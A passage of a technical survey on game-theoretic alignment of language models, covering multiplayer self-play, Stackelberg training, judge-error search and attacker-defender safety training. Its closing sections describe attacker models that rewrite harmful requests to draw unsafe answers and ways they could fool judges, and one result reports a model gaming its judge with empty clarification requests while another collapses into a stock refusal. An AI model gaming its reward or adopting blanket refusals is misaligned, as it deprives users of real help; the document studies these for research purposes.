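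The claim can fail, as in this small example. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, and three models take turns being the only one to answer A. A model gets 1/2 of the users on its turn and 1/4 otherwise, so it averages 1/3. Always answering A would also have given it 1/3, and always answering B would have given it 0.28, so no model has any regret. Each model answers A a third of the time on average, but these average policies are not an equilibrium, because against two opponents playing the average policy, always answering A gets 0.37 of the users, while the average policy gets 0.33.

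Wu and colleagues also write that symmetric treatment ensures all players use the same policy at equilibrium. The 60/40 example is a counterexample, because two models answering A and one answering B is an equilibrium. Every player would lose by switching, so a sufficiently small KL penalty doesn't eliminate this equilibrium.

### Different judges

In a second version of MNPO, each player has its own judge, for instance one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this game is general-sum and that their convergence guarantee doesn't apply. They treat the policies as nearly stable if no player could gain much by deviating alone, but their experiments report benchmark scores, not how much each player could gain.

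The loss again compares only pairs from one model. Model i writes two responses and judge i compares them, while the other models' current policies serve as references. Suppose that the references have equal weights that sum to one and that the target for h is η times the difference between judge i's scores. An exact fit then gives

log πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) = average over j ≠ i of log πⱼ,ₜ(y) + η · rᵢ(y) + constant

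Averaged over the players, a response's log-probability changes in each round by η times its mean score, apart from the constant. The differences between the models stay bounded. With three players, model i's deviation from the average log-probability settles at two thirds of η times the deviation of its judge's score from the average score. The models therefore move together toward the responses with the highest average score, much as a single model trained on the averaged reward would. This would make training stable, but the models may not reach an equilibrium of the game in which each maximizes its own judge's score.

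### Benchmark results

Wu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds. The checkpoint version used preferences from one reward model, ArmoRM, and the version with three judges used ArmoRM and two others. GPT-5-mini evaluated the trained models' responses to three sets of open-ended prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard report win rates in percent (adjusted for length in AlpacaEval), and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. The baselines included DPO and SimPO, which use no self-play, and SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) and INPO, which are two-player self-play methods.

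| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past checkpoints | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| MNPO, three judges: ArmoRM's model | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| MNPO, three judges: Skywork's model | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
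| MNPO, three judges: Athene's model | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

The checkpoint version of MNPO beat every baseline on all three benchmarks, but the margin was clear only on Arena-Hard. Its lead over INPO held with three different evaluators, averaging 1.0 points with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older GPT-4 over three runs. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, it scored 42.9 on AlpacaEval to INPO's 41.5. Some of the lead may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues searched over the checkpoint weights and η for their own method but ran INPO with its published settings. They also point out that MNPO surpasses some much larger models on Arena-Hard, including Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, but the starting model already did.

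Increasing the number of "players" from one to four gave AlpacaEval scores of 53.3, 54.3, 57.3 and 57.4. Nearly all of the gain came by the time the third player, a second reference model, was added. This is consistent with the view that the method works by stabilizing the policy, though it doesn't prove it.

The average score on seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense rose from 70.3 for the starting model to 71.1. About nine tenths of that increase came from one test, GPQA. Wu and colleagues also emphasize that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but it solved only one of the 30 problems (3.33 percent).

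Adding a third judge to the version with separate judges raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points over two judges. There is no comparison with a single model trained on the average of the three judges' scores, which the analysis above suggests would behave similarly. None of these results tests convergence to an equilibrium, since a rate of 1/√T guarantees little after three rounds. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) builds on the method to train image-generating diffusion models by self-play.

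### Cai and Zheng's alignment game

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a chat service that can show a user k responses and let the user choose. They ask which policy the service should sample from so that users with conflicting tastes all find something they like. Their criterion is the win rate of k independent samples from one policy against a single response from any other policy. Each user judges the k samples by the one they like best, and a tie counts as a win for the k samples.

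They answer with a game among k + 1 policies. Each policy gives one response, and its payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that response to all k others. When users have fixed rankings, a tie among identical responses gives every policy a payoff of zero, so ties make this game non-zero-sum too.

The main theorem is that k samples from any symmetric equilibrium policy π⋆ win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

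1. The game is finite and treats all players alike, so a symmetric equilibrium π⋆ exists by Nash's theorem for symmetric games.
2. Draw k + 1 responses independently from π⋆. For any given user, at most one of them is strictly better than all the rest, and each is equally likely to be that one. A player at the equilibrium therefore earns at most 1/(k + 1).
3. No player can gain by deviating, so no other policy earns more than 1/(k + 1) against k samples from π⋆.
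4. Whenever the challenger is not strictly preferred, the k samples win or tie. They therefore win at least 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1) of the time.

This argument does not use the minimax theorem, but Cai and Zheng mention that Charikar and colleagues independently proved a similar result for rankings by applying the theorem to an asymmetric two-player game.

No method can guarantee a win rate above k/(k + 1) in general. Suppose there are m possible responses and users' rankings are random. A set of k responses includes only a few of the m, and it beats most of the others exactly k/(k + 1) of the time. The best guaranteed win rate is at most k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m), which approaches k/(k + 1) as m grows.

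The theorem also implies some diversity when users have fixed rankings. If more than 1/(k + 1) of users rank a response first, π⋆ must sometimes give it, since otherwise a challenger that always gave it would win more often than the theorem allows. With k = 9, this applies to any response that more than a tenth of users rank first. A policy that chooses uniformly among all responses would also satisfy every user eventually, but it would need roughly as many samples as there are possible responses.

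If a service draws ℓ samples from a policy designed for k samples, Cai and Zheng's guarantee is ℓ/(k + 1) for ℓ up to k and k/(k + 1) for larger ℓ.

### A 60/40 split with two samples

Return to the population in which 60 percent of users prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, and let k = 2. Three policies each answer A with probability p. A response of A wins only if the user prefers A and both opponents answer B. The payoffs are

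0.6(1 − p)² for A

0.4p² for B

In a symmetric equilibrium, responses A and B must earn the same payoff, so p/(1 − p) = √1.5 and p is about 0.55. Each response then earns 0.12 against two samples from the equilibrium policy, so the two samples win or tie with probability 0.88 whether the challenger answers A or B. With five samples, the corresponding equilibrium policy wins or ties with probability 0.98. A model that always answers A wins against B with probability 0.60, however many samples it draws.

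If the model always answers A, 60 percent of users find their favorite among the two samples, compared with 76 percent at the equilibrium. The remaining users miss out at the equilibrium because the samples are independent and turn out identical about half the time. A model that wrote both responses together could always offer one A and one B and would never lose. Cai and Zheng reject this approach because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k, the usual training methods produce one response at a time, and independent samples can be generated in parallel.

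Diversity lowers the win rate only slightly when users see a single response. One sample from the equilibrium policy wins 46 percent of comparisons with a model that always answers A, if a tie counts as half a win.

The 0.88 figure depends on counting ties as wins. The table shows how often two samples win against the worst single challenger under this rule and under random tie-breaking, where a user who sees several copies of a favorite picks one at random.

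| Policy | Ties count as wins | Ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A with probability 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| A with probability 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With random tie-breaking, the symmetric equilibrium moves to p = 0.80 and its guarantee is exactly 2/3, not far above the 0.60 guaranteed by always answering A. Counting ties as wins makes more sense if the aim is to serve users, because a user who finds their favorite answer among the samples has no reason to prefer the challenger's copy of it.

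Plackett-Luce preferences behave like the last column when each group of users strongly prefers its favorite, because the model treats every copy of a response as a separate chance to win. Two copies of A beat an equally good B with probability 2/3. This weakens the link between the guarantee and diversity, because if all users share one Plackett-Luce model, k copies of the response with the highest reward win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single response. Real users gain nothing from seeing the same text twice, so rankings describe duplicates better.

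Cai and Zheng use a two-response population like this one to criticize Nash learning from human feedback. When a bare majority prefers A, the method's equilibrium policy always answers A, so drawing more samples doesn't help. This result depends on the usual convention that identical responses get half a win each. If the maximizing player won every tie, even the two-player solution would answer A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

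Cai and Zheng make the same objection to MNPO. With averaged pairwise win rates, the two-player equilibrium policy remains an equilibrium of the multiplayer game, so the larger game offers no theoretical advantage. They accept that training against diverse opponents improved the benchmark scores, but point out that different opponents break the symmetry, so this training no longer solves the original game. Their criticism fits the update that Wu and colleagues use, but the printed objective is one-against-many and, apart from the KL penalty and the treatment of ties, is the alignment game with n = k + 1.

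### Training on the alignment game

For more than two players, Cai and Zheng first consider training in which all players share one policy. The players repeatedly take a gradient step to raise their own payoff, then project the result back onto the set of probability distributions. Cai and Zheng prove that this process has at least one fixed point and that every fixed point is a symmetric equilibrium. If training converges, it has therefore found an equilibrium, but the result doesn't establish that it converges.

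Their second result uses no-regret learning. Let one model play k copies of itself for T rounds. To answer a prompt, pick one round at random and draw all k samples from that round's policy. The samples then win at least

k/(k + 1) − regret per round

of the time. With multiplicative weights, coming within ε of k/(k + 1) takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

A concavity property that Cai and Zheng prove for another purpose improves this result. They consider *random utility* preferences, in which each sampled response gets a score drawn from a distribution that depends on the response and the user's type, and the highest score wins. Rankings and mixtures of Plackett-Luce models both qualify. For a fixed user and a fixed score for the challenger's response, the probability z that one sample falls short of that score is linear in the policy. All k samples fall short with probability zᵏ, so the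 win rate is 1 − zᵏ, which is concave in the policy. The average of the T policies therefore does at least as well as a random choice among them, and a developer can train one model to imitate the average instead of storing all T versions.

If ties can't occur, or users break them at random, it also follows that the average policy approaches a symmetric equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T when a single model plays copies of itself and learns from one-against-many win rates. This convergence can fail for three separate models.

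The same property restores a saddle point. Cai and Zheng let the challenger draw ℓ samples from its own policy q, and define

Φ(p, q) = probability that k samples from p beat ℓ samples from q

This is concave in p by the argument above and convex in q by a similar one, so Sion's theorem applies. To find the value, let both sides use the same policy. Each of the k + ℓ samples is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one comes from the first side with probability k/(k + ℓ). If there are no ties, or ties are broken at random, this probability is the value of the game, and some policy is optimal for both players. If ties count as wins for the first side, the value can be higher.

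The alignment-game equilibrium guarantees (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1) against an opponent that can coordinate its ℓ responses. With four samples against two, that is 0.60, compared with 0.67 against independent samples. Nobody knows whether the lower guarantee is the best possible.

When ℓ = 1 and ties don't occur, the optimal policies of this two-player zero-sum game are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the alignment game, meaning those where all k + 1 players use the same policy. In both cases, the condition is that no challenger wins more than 1/(k + 1) of the time. The equivalence holds even though the alignment game looks far from zero-sum, but it doesn't cover equilibria where players use different policies. Cai and Zheng give an example with three players and a population that unanimously prefers A. Two players answering A and one answering B is an equilibrium, because the player answering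 B scores nothing but can't score by switching either.

The two-player game is not symmetric when k and ℓ differ, but training still requires only one model. Φ(r, r) is the same for every policy r, so when both players have the same policy and shift it in the same direction, their effects on Φ cancel. The first player's best direction for raising Φ is therefore also the second player's best direction for lowering it. If both start from the same policy, they make the same updates and stay identical.

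Cai and Zheng use this gradient in COMAL, the method of moving reference models from the previous section. For a response y, the gradient is k times the win rate of a set made up of y and k − 1 other samples against ℓ further samples. They prove that the current policy then converges to an optimal one, but give no convergence rate. The proof needs the same kind of assumption about the initial policy that COMAL needs in ordinary preference games.

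Cai and Zheng have not tested any of this on language models. They expect the extra sampling to be manageable for moderate k, and suggest adapting existing self-play methods by changing the payoff. The guarantee also depends on somebody picking the best of the k responses. Users may not want to read them all, and if a model chooses for them, its mistakes lower the win rate users get.

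## Games in which one model moves first

In all the games so far, no model sees another's response before giving its own. Suppose instead that one model, the *leader*, answers first, and the other, the *follower*, reads that answer before replying. We can solve this game by *backward induction*, first finding the follower's best reply to each possible answer and then picking the leader's best answer given those replies. This requires neither the minimax theorem nor a fixed-point theorem.

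In the cycle from the opening section, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader wins 0.4 by answering A, 0.2 by answering B and 0.3 by answering C, so it should answer A. It would win 0.5 if both models moved at once. Randomizing doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the leader's response before replying.

The leader is at a disadvantage because its response is visible to the follower, not because it moves first. If only the leader's policy were visible, the leader could play the equilibrium mix and win half the time. Revealing the follower's rule in advance (C against A, A against B, B against C) would not help the leader, which would still do best with A and win with probability 0.4.

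Cai and colleagues give the general definition in their survey of game-theoretic alignment. Let the leader's payoff be u₁ and the follower's u₂. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* satisfies

π₂⋆(π₁) maximizes u₂(π₁, π₂) over π₂, for every π₁

π₁⋆ maximizes u₁(π₁, π₂⋆(π₁)) over π₁

The definition assumes a fixed choice of one best reply for each π₁. In a zero-sum game the choice doesn't matter, because all of the follower's best replies to a given π₁ give the leader the same payoff. In other games, the choice can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

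### Commitment and ties

In the joint-answer game, an order of moves settles which equilibrium the models reach. If model 1 commits to writing short, model 2's best reply is short, and they earn 0.9 and 0.6. Commitment can also achieve more than any Nash equilibrium does. Suppose that model 2's judge only wants the halves to match, while model 1's judge likes a short first half and, even more, a long second half:

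| | Model 2 short | Model 2 long |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 short | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Model 1 long | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |

If both models move at once, model 1 writes short because that earns it more whatever model 2 does. Model 2 therefore writes short too, and model 1 earns 0.4. Suppose instead that model 1 commits to writing short with probability p, and that model 2's choice can depend on p but not on the first half. Model 2 then writes long if p is below 1/2 and short if p is above it. As long as model 2 writes long, model 1 earns 0.6 + 0.2p, so it gains by raising p toward 1/2. At exactly 1/2, model 2 earns the same either way, and model 1 earns 0.7 if model 2 writes long and 0.3 if it writes short.

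In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, which gives model 1 a payoff of 0.7 here. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, no best commitment exists, because model 1's payoff rises toward 0.7 as p approaches 1/2 from below but drops sharply at 1/2. The usual argument for assuming favorable ties is that the leader can get arbitrarily close to 0.7 without them.

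At p = 0.49, however, model 2 prefers long by only 0.004. If imperfect training leads it to write short anyway, model 1's payoff falls from about 0.70 to 0.30. If model 1 always writes long, it earns only 0.6, but model 2 then prefers long by 0.2.

This fragility is typical. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls a commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader. It proves that when both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability one, either a single response and stable, or randomized and unstable. This is because the leader's payoff is linear in its policy as long as the follower's reply stays the same, so, barring exact coincidences, the leader gains by shifting probability until it always gives a single response or the follower is indifferent between its reply and another.

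*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if committing to a single response is optimal for the leader in a nondegenerate game, that response and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would prefer some other response to that reply, and could gain by giving it a small probability without changing what the follower does. So in almost every two-player game, the best commitment either selects an existing Nash equilibrium or depends on a tie between the follower's replies.

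Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The argument is short if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can get at least its payoff in any Nash equilibrium by committing to its policy from that equilibrium, since the follower's equilibrium policy is a best reply to it. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommendation the mediator might give the follower determines a conditional distribution over the leader's responses. The leader could commit to that distribution as a policy, and the follower's recommended response is a best reply to it. The leader's correlated payoff is an average over these cases, so committing to the best of the conditional policies gives it at least as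 much.

In nongeneric games, the leader's payoff may depend on how the follower breaks ties. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players. The guarantee also requires that the follower know the policy but not the response, and the cycle is an example of how it can fail otherwise. In the game above, a follower that sees the first half will match it, so model 1 writes long and earns 0.6 instead of 0.7.

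A KL penalty on the follower removes ties among its best responses, so the leader always has a best commitment. With a uniform reference and no penalty on the leader, the leader does best by writing short 39 percent of the time at τ = 0.01 and 6 percent at τ = 0.1. But there can be several best commitments, because the leader's payoff need not be concave once the follower's reaction is included. At τ of about 0.19, for example, writing short 26 percent of the time and always writing short are equally good.

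### Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models on a game in which the follower sees the response. The leader's policy is π(y | x) and the follower's is ω(y′ | x, y), with reference policies μ and ν. They solve

max over π of min over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) + τ₂ · KL(ω, ν) − τ₁ · KL(π, μ)

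There is one judge and one objective, so the game is constant-sum. For each prompt and leader's answer, the follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem whose reward is its win rate against that answer:

ω⋆(y′ | x, y) ∝ ν(y′ | x, y) · exp(P(y′ ≻ y | x)/τ₂)

This reply doesn't depend on how often the leader gives y. Each of the leader's answers therefore has a fixed value, so the leader's problem is also an RLHF problem. If both penalties are positive, each problem has a unique solution, and so does the game. Without penalties, at least one solution is deterministic, as in the cycle.

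The published proof contains an error that does not affect uniqueness. It evaluates the leader's answers by their win rates alone and omits the follower's penalty, which the objective includes. In the cycle with uniform references and both weights at 0.1, the leader answers A 62 percent of the time in the correct solution, but 67 percent under the printed formula. The printed formula is the solution to a different game, in which each model's objective includes only its own penalty. That change does not affect the equilibrium when the models move simultaneously, but it does when one moves first, because the follower's average penalty depends on which answers the leader gives.

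The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, moves the leader's policy up the gradient of the objective and the follower's policy down it, with larger steps for the follower. For language models, one network plays both roles. As the leader it receives the user's prompt, and as the follower it also receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The objective is concave in the leader's policy and convex in the follower's, so when the policies are stored as tables of probabilities, their averages over training steps come within ε of equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² steps. Pásztor and colleagues have no such guarantee for the policies at the latest step or for networks.

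The main experiments use a judge made of five reward models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Lower scores are better for the last two. The preference for one response over another is the share of the five models on which the first does at least as well as the second. On 57 percent of validation prompts, the preferences among 20 responses contained a cycle. The table gives win rates in percent against Nash-MD-PG, the practical algorithm of Munos and colleagues, scored by the judge used in training.

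| Starting model | Leader against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against Nash-MD-PG | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

The follower clearly improves on the leader's answers. But it uses more computation than Nash-MD-PG, because it writes a second answer after reading a first, and at the two larger sizes it still does no better than draw with Nash-MD-PG. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped. Training for revision helps at least at 0.5B, where they also instructed Nash-MD-PG to improve its own answers. Its revisions won 49 percent of comparisons with its first answers, while the trained follower's revisions of those same answers won 60 percent.

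With equal step weights for leader and follower, the 1.5B model learned to answer every prompt in both roles with a short, empty request for more information. The judge scored these replies well on verbosity and complexity, and each role won about 85 percent of comparisons with the starting model, the best result in that series.

In a larger run, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with a separate 70-billion-parameter judge. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent as leader and 44.6 percent as follower. A version that other researchers had trained with DPO from the same starting point scored 33.4 percent. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the model improved from 67.5 to 71.7 percent as leader but fell to 61.9 percent as follower. The follower's longer prompt may explain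 the drop, since the untrained model also did worse as a follower.

### Refining an answer for one user

Training uses the preferences of a population, but each answer goes to a single user, who may ask for another. Pásztor and colleagues let the follower revise its own previous answer each time the user asks. Suppose users divide equally among the three rankings that produced a majority cycle in the opening section. The follower's best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A, so every user sees their favorite within three answers. Three independent samples from the uniform Nash policy include a user's favorite only 70 percent of the time, because samples can repeat.

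The follower's advantage depends on the cycle in preferences. The 60/40 population of the previous section has no cycle. The leader answers A, and the follower's best reply is also A, which wins half the time, while B would win only 40 percent of the time. The 40 percent of people who prefer B therefore never see it, even if they ask repeatedly. The alignment game of Cai and Zheng handles this population better because its equilibrium policy gives both responses.

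Pásztor and colleagues tested refinement by drawing an attribute at random to stand for the user and letting each model keep its best of N answers. The 0.5B model's win rate against the starting model, which also got N answers, rose from 73.8 percent at N = 1 to 77.3 percent at N = 2, then fell to 76.5 percent at N = 5. Over the same range, Nash-MD-PG went from 72.6 to 71.8 percent, and the RLHF baseline fell from 59.4 to 33.8 percent because it had collapsed into one stock refusal. Nearly all of the benefit of refinement therefore came from the first revision. The effect also varied by attribute, with correctness rising from 67 to 80 percent and complexity falling from 71 to 59 percent.

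### Searching for a judge's mistakes

The same order of moves can test the judge. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train five preference models on different data and measure their disagreement about a pair of responses by the variance of their predictions, u(y, y′). The leader looks for answers that keep this variance low, and the follower sees the leader's answer and looks for an alternative that makes it high. The game is zero-sum because both players' objectives depend only on u, which the leader minimizes and the follower maximizes.

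Their theory covers any payoff u on finite sets of prompts and responses. Existence follows from Sion's theorem, because the penalized objective is convex in the leader's policy and concave in the follower's. When both penalties are positive, backward induction gives a unique equilibrium in closed form. Leaving out the prompt,

ω⋆(y′ | y) = ν(y′ | y) · exp(u(y, y′)/τ₂) / Z(y)

π⋆(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(−τ₂ · log Z(y)/τ₁)

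τ₂ · log Z(y) is the highest value the follower can achieve against y after subtracting its penalty. Setting u to the follower's win rate gives the game of Pásztor and colleagues, with the follower's penalty correctly included.

The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA), updates both policies at once:

ωₜ₊₁(y′ | y) ∝ ωₜ(y′ | y)^(1−η₂τ₂) · ν(y′ | y)^(η₂τ₂) · exp(η₂ · u(y, y′))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−η₁τ₁) · μ(y)^(η₁τ₁) · exp(−η₁ · rₜ(y))

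Here rₜ(y) is the payoff of the follower's current policy against y, minus its penalty. The step sizes must satisfy η₁τ₁ < η₂τ₂ ≤ 1 so that the follower learns faster than the leader. The convergence proof has three steps.

1. The follower's update does not involve the leader's policy. Taking logarithms shows that the gap between log ωₜ and log ω⋆ shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − η₂τ₂ per step, apart from a normalizing constant.
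2. The leader learns from rₜ(y) instead of the follower's best possible payoff. The difference is exactly τ₂ · KL(ωₜ, ω⋆), so it vanishes as the follower converges.
3. The leader's own gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − η₁τ₁ per step, plus this vanishing error.

The current policies of both players therefore converge exponentially, which answers a question that Pásztor and colleagues left open. If η₁τ₁ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the bound on the leader's KL divergence takes 22 steps. The result is of limited use, because anyone who can store a table of probabilities can compute the equilibrium directly from the closed form, and the theorem doesn't cover networks, which do need iterative training. Formenti and colleagues found network training very sensitive to the learning rates and often unstable until they gradually raised the follower's rate relative to the leader's.

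The experiments start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and use a larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to supply the "true" preferences. Disagreement among the five models was a moderate sign of error. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, their average prediction was wrong 24.3 percent of the time, rising to 40.6 percent in the tenth of comparisons where their predictions varied most. An average prediction close to one half was a better sign of error (47.5 percent were wrong in the closest tenth), but a follower could maximize that measure by copying the leader's answer.

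Training did produce more disagreement. In the table, "high disagreement" means a variance above the 90th percentile for pairs that the starting models wrote.

| Share of response pairs | Trained models | Starting models |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Judge's average prediction wrong | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| Both | 9.6% | 4.4% |

Formenti and colleagues emphasize that the trained models yield about twice as many detectable errors per pair generated. When labels are scarce, however, a developer could find more errors per label by generating more pairs from the starting models and labeling only those with high disagreement. Errors made up 29.7 percent of the trained models' high-disagreement pairs, while the figures for the starting models imply roughly 44 percent. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the judge on the errors, so it is unknown whether the search makes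 a judge more reliable.

Training the leader seems to keep the follower from degenerating. A follower trained against a fixed leader satisfied all the instructions in 28 percent of IFEval prompts, compared with 35 percent when the leader was also trained. The trained leader won 55 percent of comparisons with a Nash-trained model and 51 percent with a leader trained by the method of Pásztor and colleagues, although it was not trained to be preferred. However, those two models had only 63 updates each, while the trained leader had 500, and it was not compared with the starting model.

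### The same order of moves with separate payoffs

Suppose now that the leader earns u₁(y, y′) and the follower u₂(y, y′), each minus its own penalty. The existence proof from Sion's theorem no longer works, because it needs a single objective that one side maximizes and the other minimizes. But backward induction doesn't need it. The follower's formula holds with u₂ in place of u, and the leader's becomes

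π⋆(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(average of u₁(y, y′) over ω⋆(y′ | y) / τ₁)

The equilibrium is still unique for any positive penalties, however far the game is from zero-sum. In the agreement game, when the models move simultaneously, the equilibrium is unique only if τ is at least 0.5, and the models then agree only half the time. When the follower sees the leader's response, the equilibrium is unique for every positive τ, and at τ = 0.5 the follower matches the leader 88 percent of the time.

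Most of the convergence proof also holds. Step 1 is unchanged because it involves only the follower's payoff. The exact formula in step 2 fails because the follower's shortfall no longer measures the leader's error, but that error is at most the range of u₁ times the total variation distance between ωₜ and ω⋆. This distance shrinks at the follower's exponential rate, so step 3 holds with different constants, and both current policies still converge exponentially.

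When the two models have separate payoffs, the leader loses its worst-case guarantee. Its policy is best against a follower that maximizes u₂, and a different follower could leave it with a lower payoff. Ties between the follower's best responses also matter again if the follower has no penalty. An equilibrium exists under any fixed tie-breaking rule, because the leader compares only finitely many responses, but the leader's payoff depends on the rule.

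All of this requires the follower to have a best reply to every response, whatever the leader's policy. If the follower sees only the leader's policy, the leader has to account for how the follower will change, and alternating updates don't do this. In the game where model 2 matches styles, a leader that treats model 2's current policy as fixed always moves toward short responses. Both models end up writing short responses and the leader gets 0.4, but it would get 0.6 by committing to long ones.

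Training a network on some prompts changes its answers to others, which can affect whether an equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes a system with separate objectives in which a leader picks the most informative instructions and several followers train on duels that their peers judge. It defines the equilibrium as a point where neither the leader nor the followers can improve while the other side's behavior stays fixed, and approximates it by alternating updates. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the followers' best answers to one instruction don't depend on which others the leader picks. Otherwise, the leader might gain by choosing instructions for their effect on what the followers learn, and the alternating updates would miss that gain.

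## Attacker and defender models with separate judges

Some developers treat safety training as a game with a leader and a follower. An *attacker* model first rewrites a request in a way that is likely to draw a wrong response. The *defender*, the model the developer wants to make safe, then answers the rewritten prompt. In the older approach, developers train an attacker against a fixed defender, retrain the defender on the prompts that worked, and repeat. If both models train at once, each faces the other's current version.

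In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender model together in a system called AdvGame. They argue that the game should not be zero-sum, and they compare AdvGame with the zero-sum system Self-RedTeam.

### The zero-sum version

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind COMAL, introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One network plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and benign requests. The defender is rewarded for harmless responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering benign ones, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Training includes benign requests because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

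Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealized version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

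If the defender randomizes, this argument applies only to its average score for each prompt, and a prompt that draws unsafe responses half the time could still average zero. *MAGIC* (2026), a later attacker-defender system, avoids this problem by treating the game as sequential. The defender must then give a best reply even to prompts that the attacker never sends, and an unsafe response is never a best reply when the defender can refuse. Neither guarantee holds exactly with a KL penalty, because every response that the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability.

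Self-RedTeam's rewards also include terms for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as soft constraints on a zero-sum game. A simpler justification for the attacker's terms is that they depend only on its own prompts, so the game remains strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. The defender's formatting reward can depend on both models, since some prompts may make formatting errors more likely, but the departure from that equivalence is probably small.

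### AdvGame's objectives and judges

In AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate networks. Let s be the original request and c its class, harmful or benign. The attacker's policy ρ(x | c, s) produces a rewritten prompt x, and the defender's policy π(y | x) produces a response y. Each model maximizes its own objective:

attacker: average of R_att(c, s, x, y) − τ · KL(ρ, ρ_ref)

defender: average of R_def(c, s, x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

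The rewards R_att and R_def are the scores that would explain each judge's preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. One language model acts as both judges, with different instructions for each role. It checks for either *compliance*, meaning a direct and helpful answer, or *deflection*, meaning a readable response that engages with the topic but withholds what the request asks for. A blunt refusal counts as a weak deflection.

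| Original request | Defender's judge prefers | Attacker's judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The better deflection | The more compliant response |
| Benign | The more compliant response | The better deflection |

The defender's judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and the attacker's judge compares two prompts by the defender's responses to them. Neither judge compares the attacker with the defender, but each model affects how the other's outputs compare.

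Both judges see the original request but not the rewritten prompt. An attacker could exploit this by turning a benign request into a different benign one. The defender would answer the new request properly, and the judge would mistake the answer for a deflection. A third check therefore tests whether each rewritten prompt is faithful to the original. A faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one, and the defender learns nothing from responses to unfaithful prompts.

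### Why the attacker does not get the negative reward

Paulus and colleagues considered giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, but rejected this because the attacker could then succeed by making the defender produce nonsense. The defender's judge would rate nonsense badly for either class of request, since it is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. They expect that this would be too easy for the attacker and that the resulting defender would not be robust.

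With the swapped criteria, the two rewards for a faithful prompt add up to the response's compliance score plus its deflection score. This total varies because deflection is not the exact opposite of compliance. Nonsense scores badly on both, while a readable partial answer can score fairly well on both. Both models can therefore earn more reward when responses are readable. The total does not generally split into one term per model, because the response depends on both the prompt and the defender.

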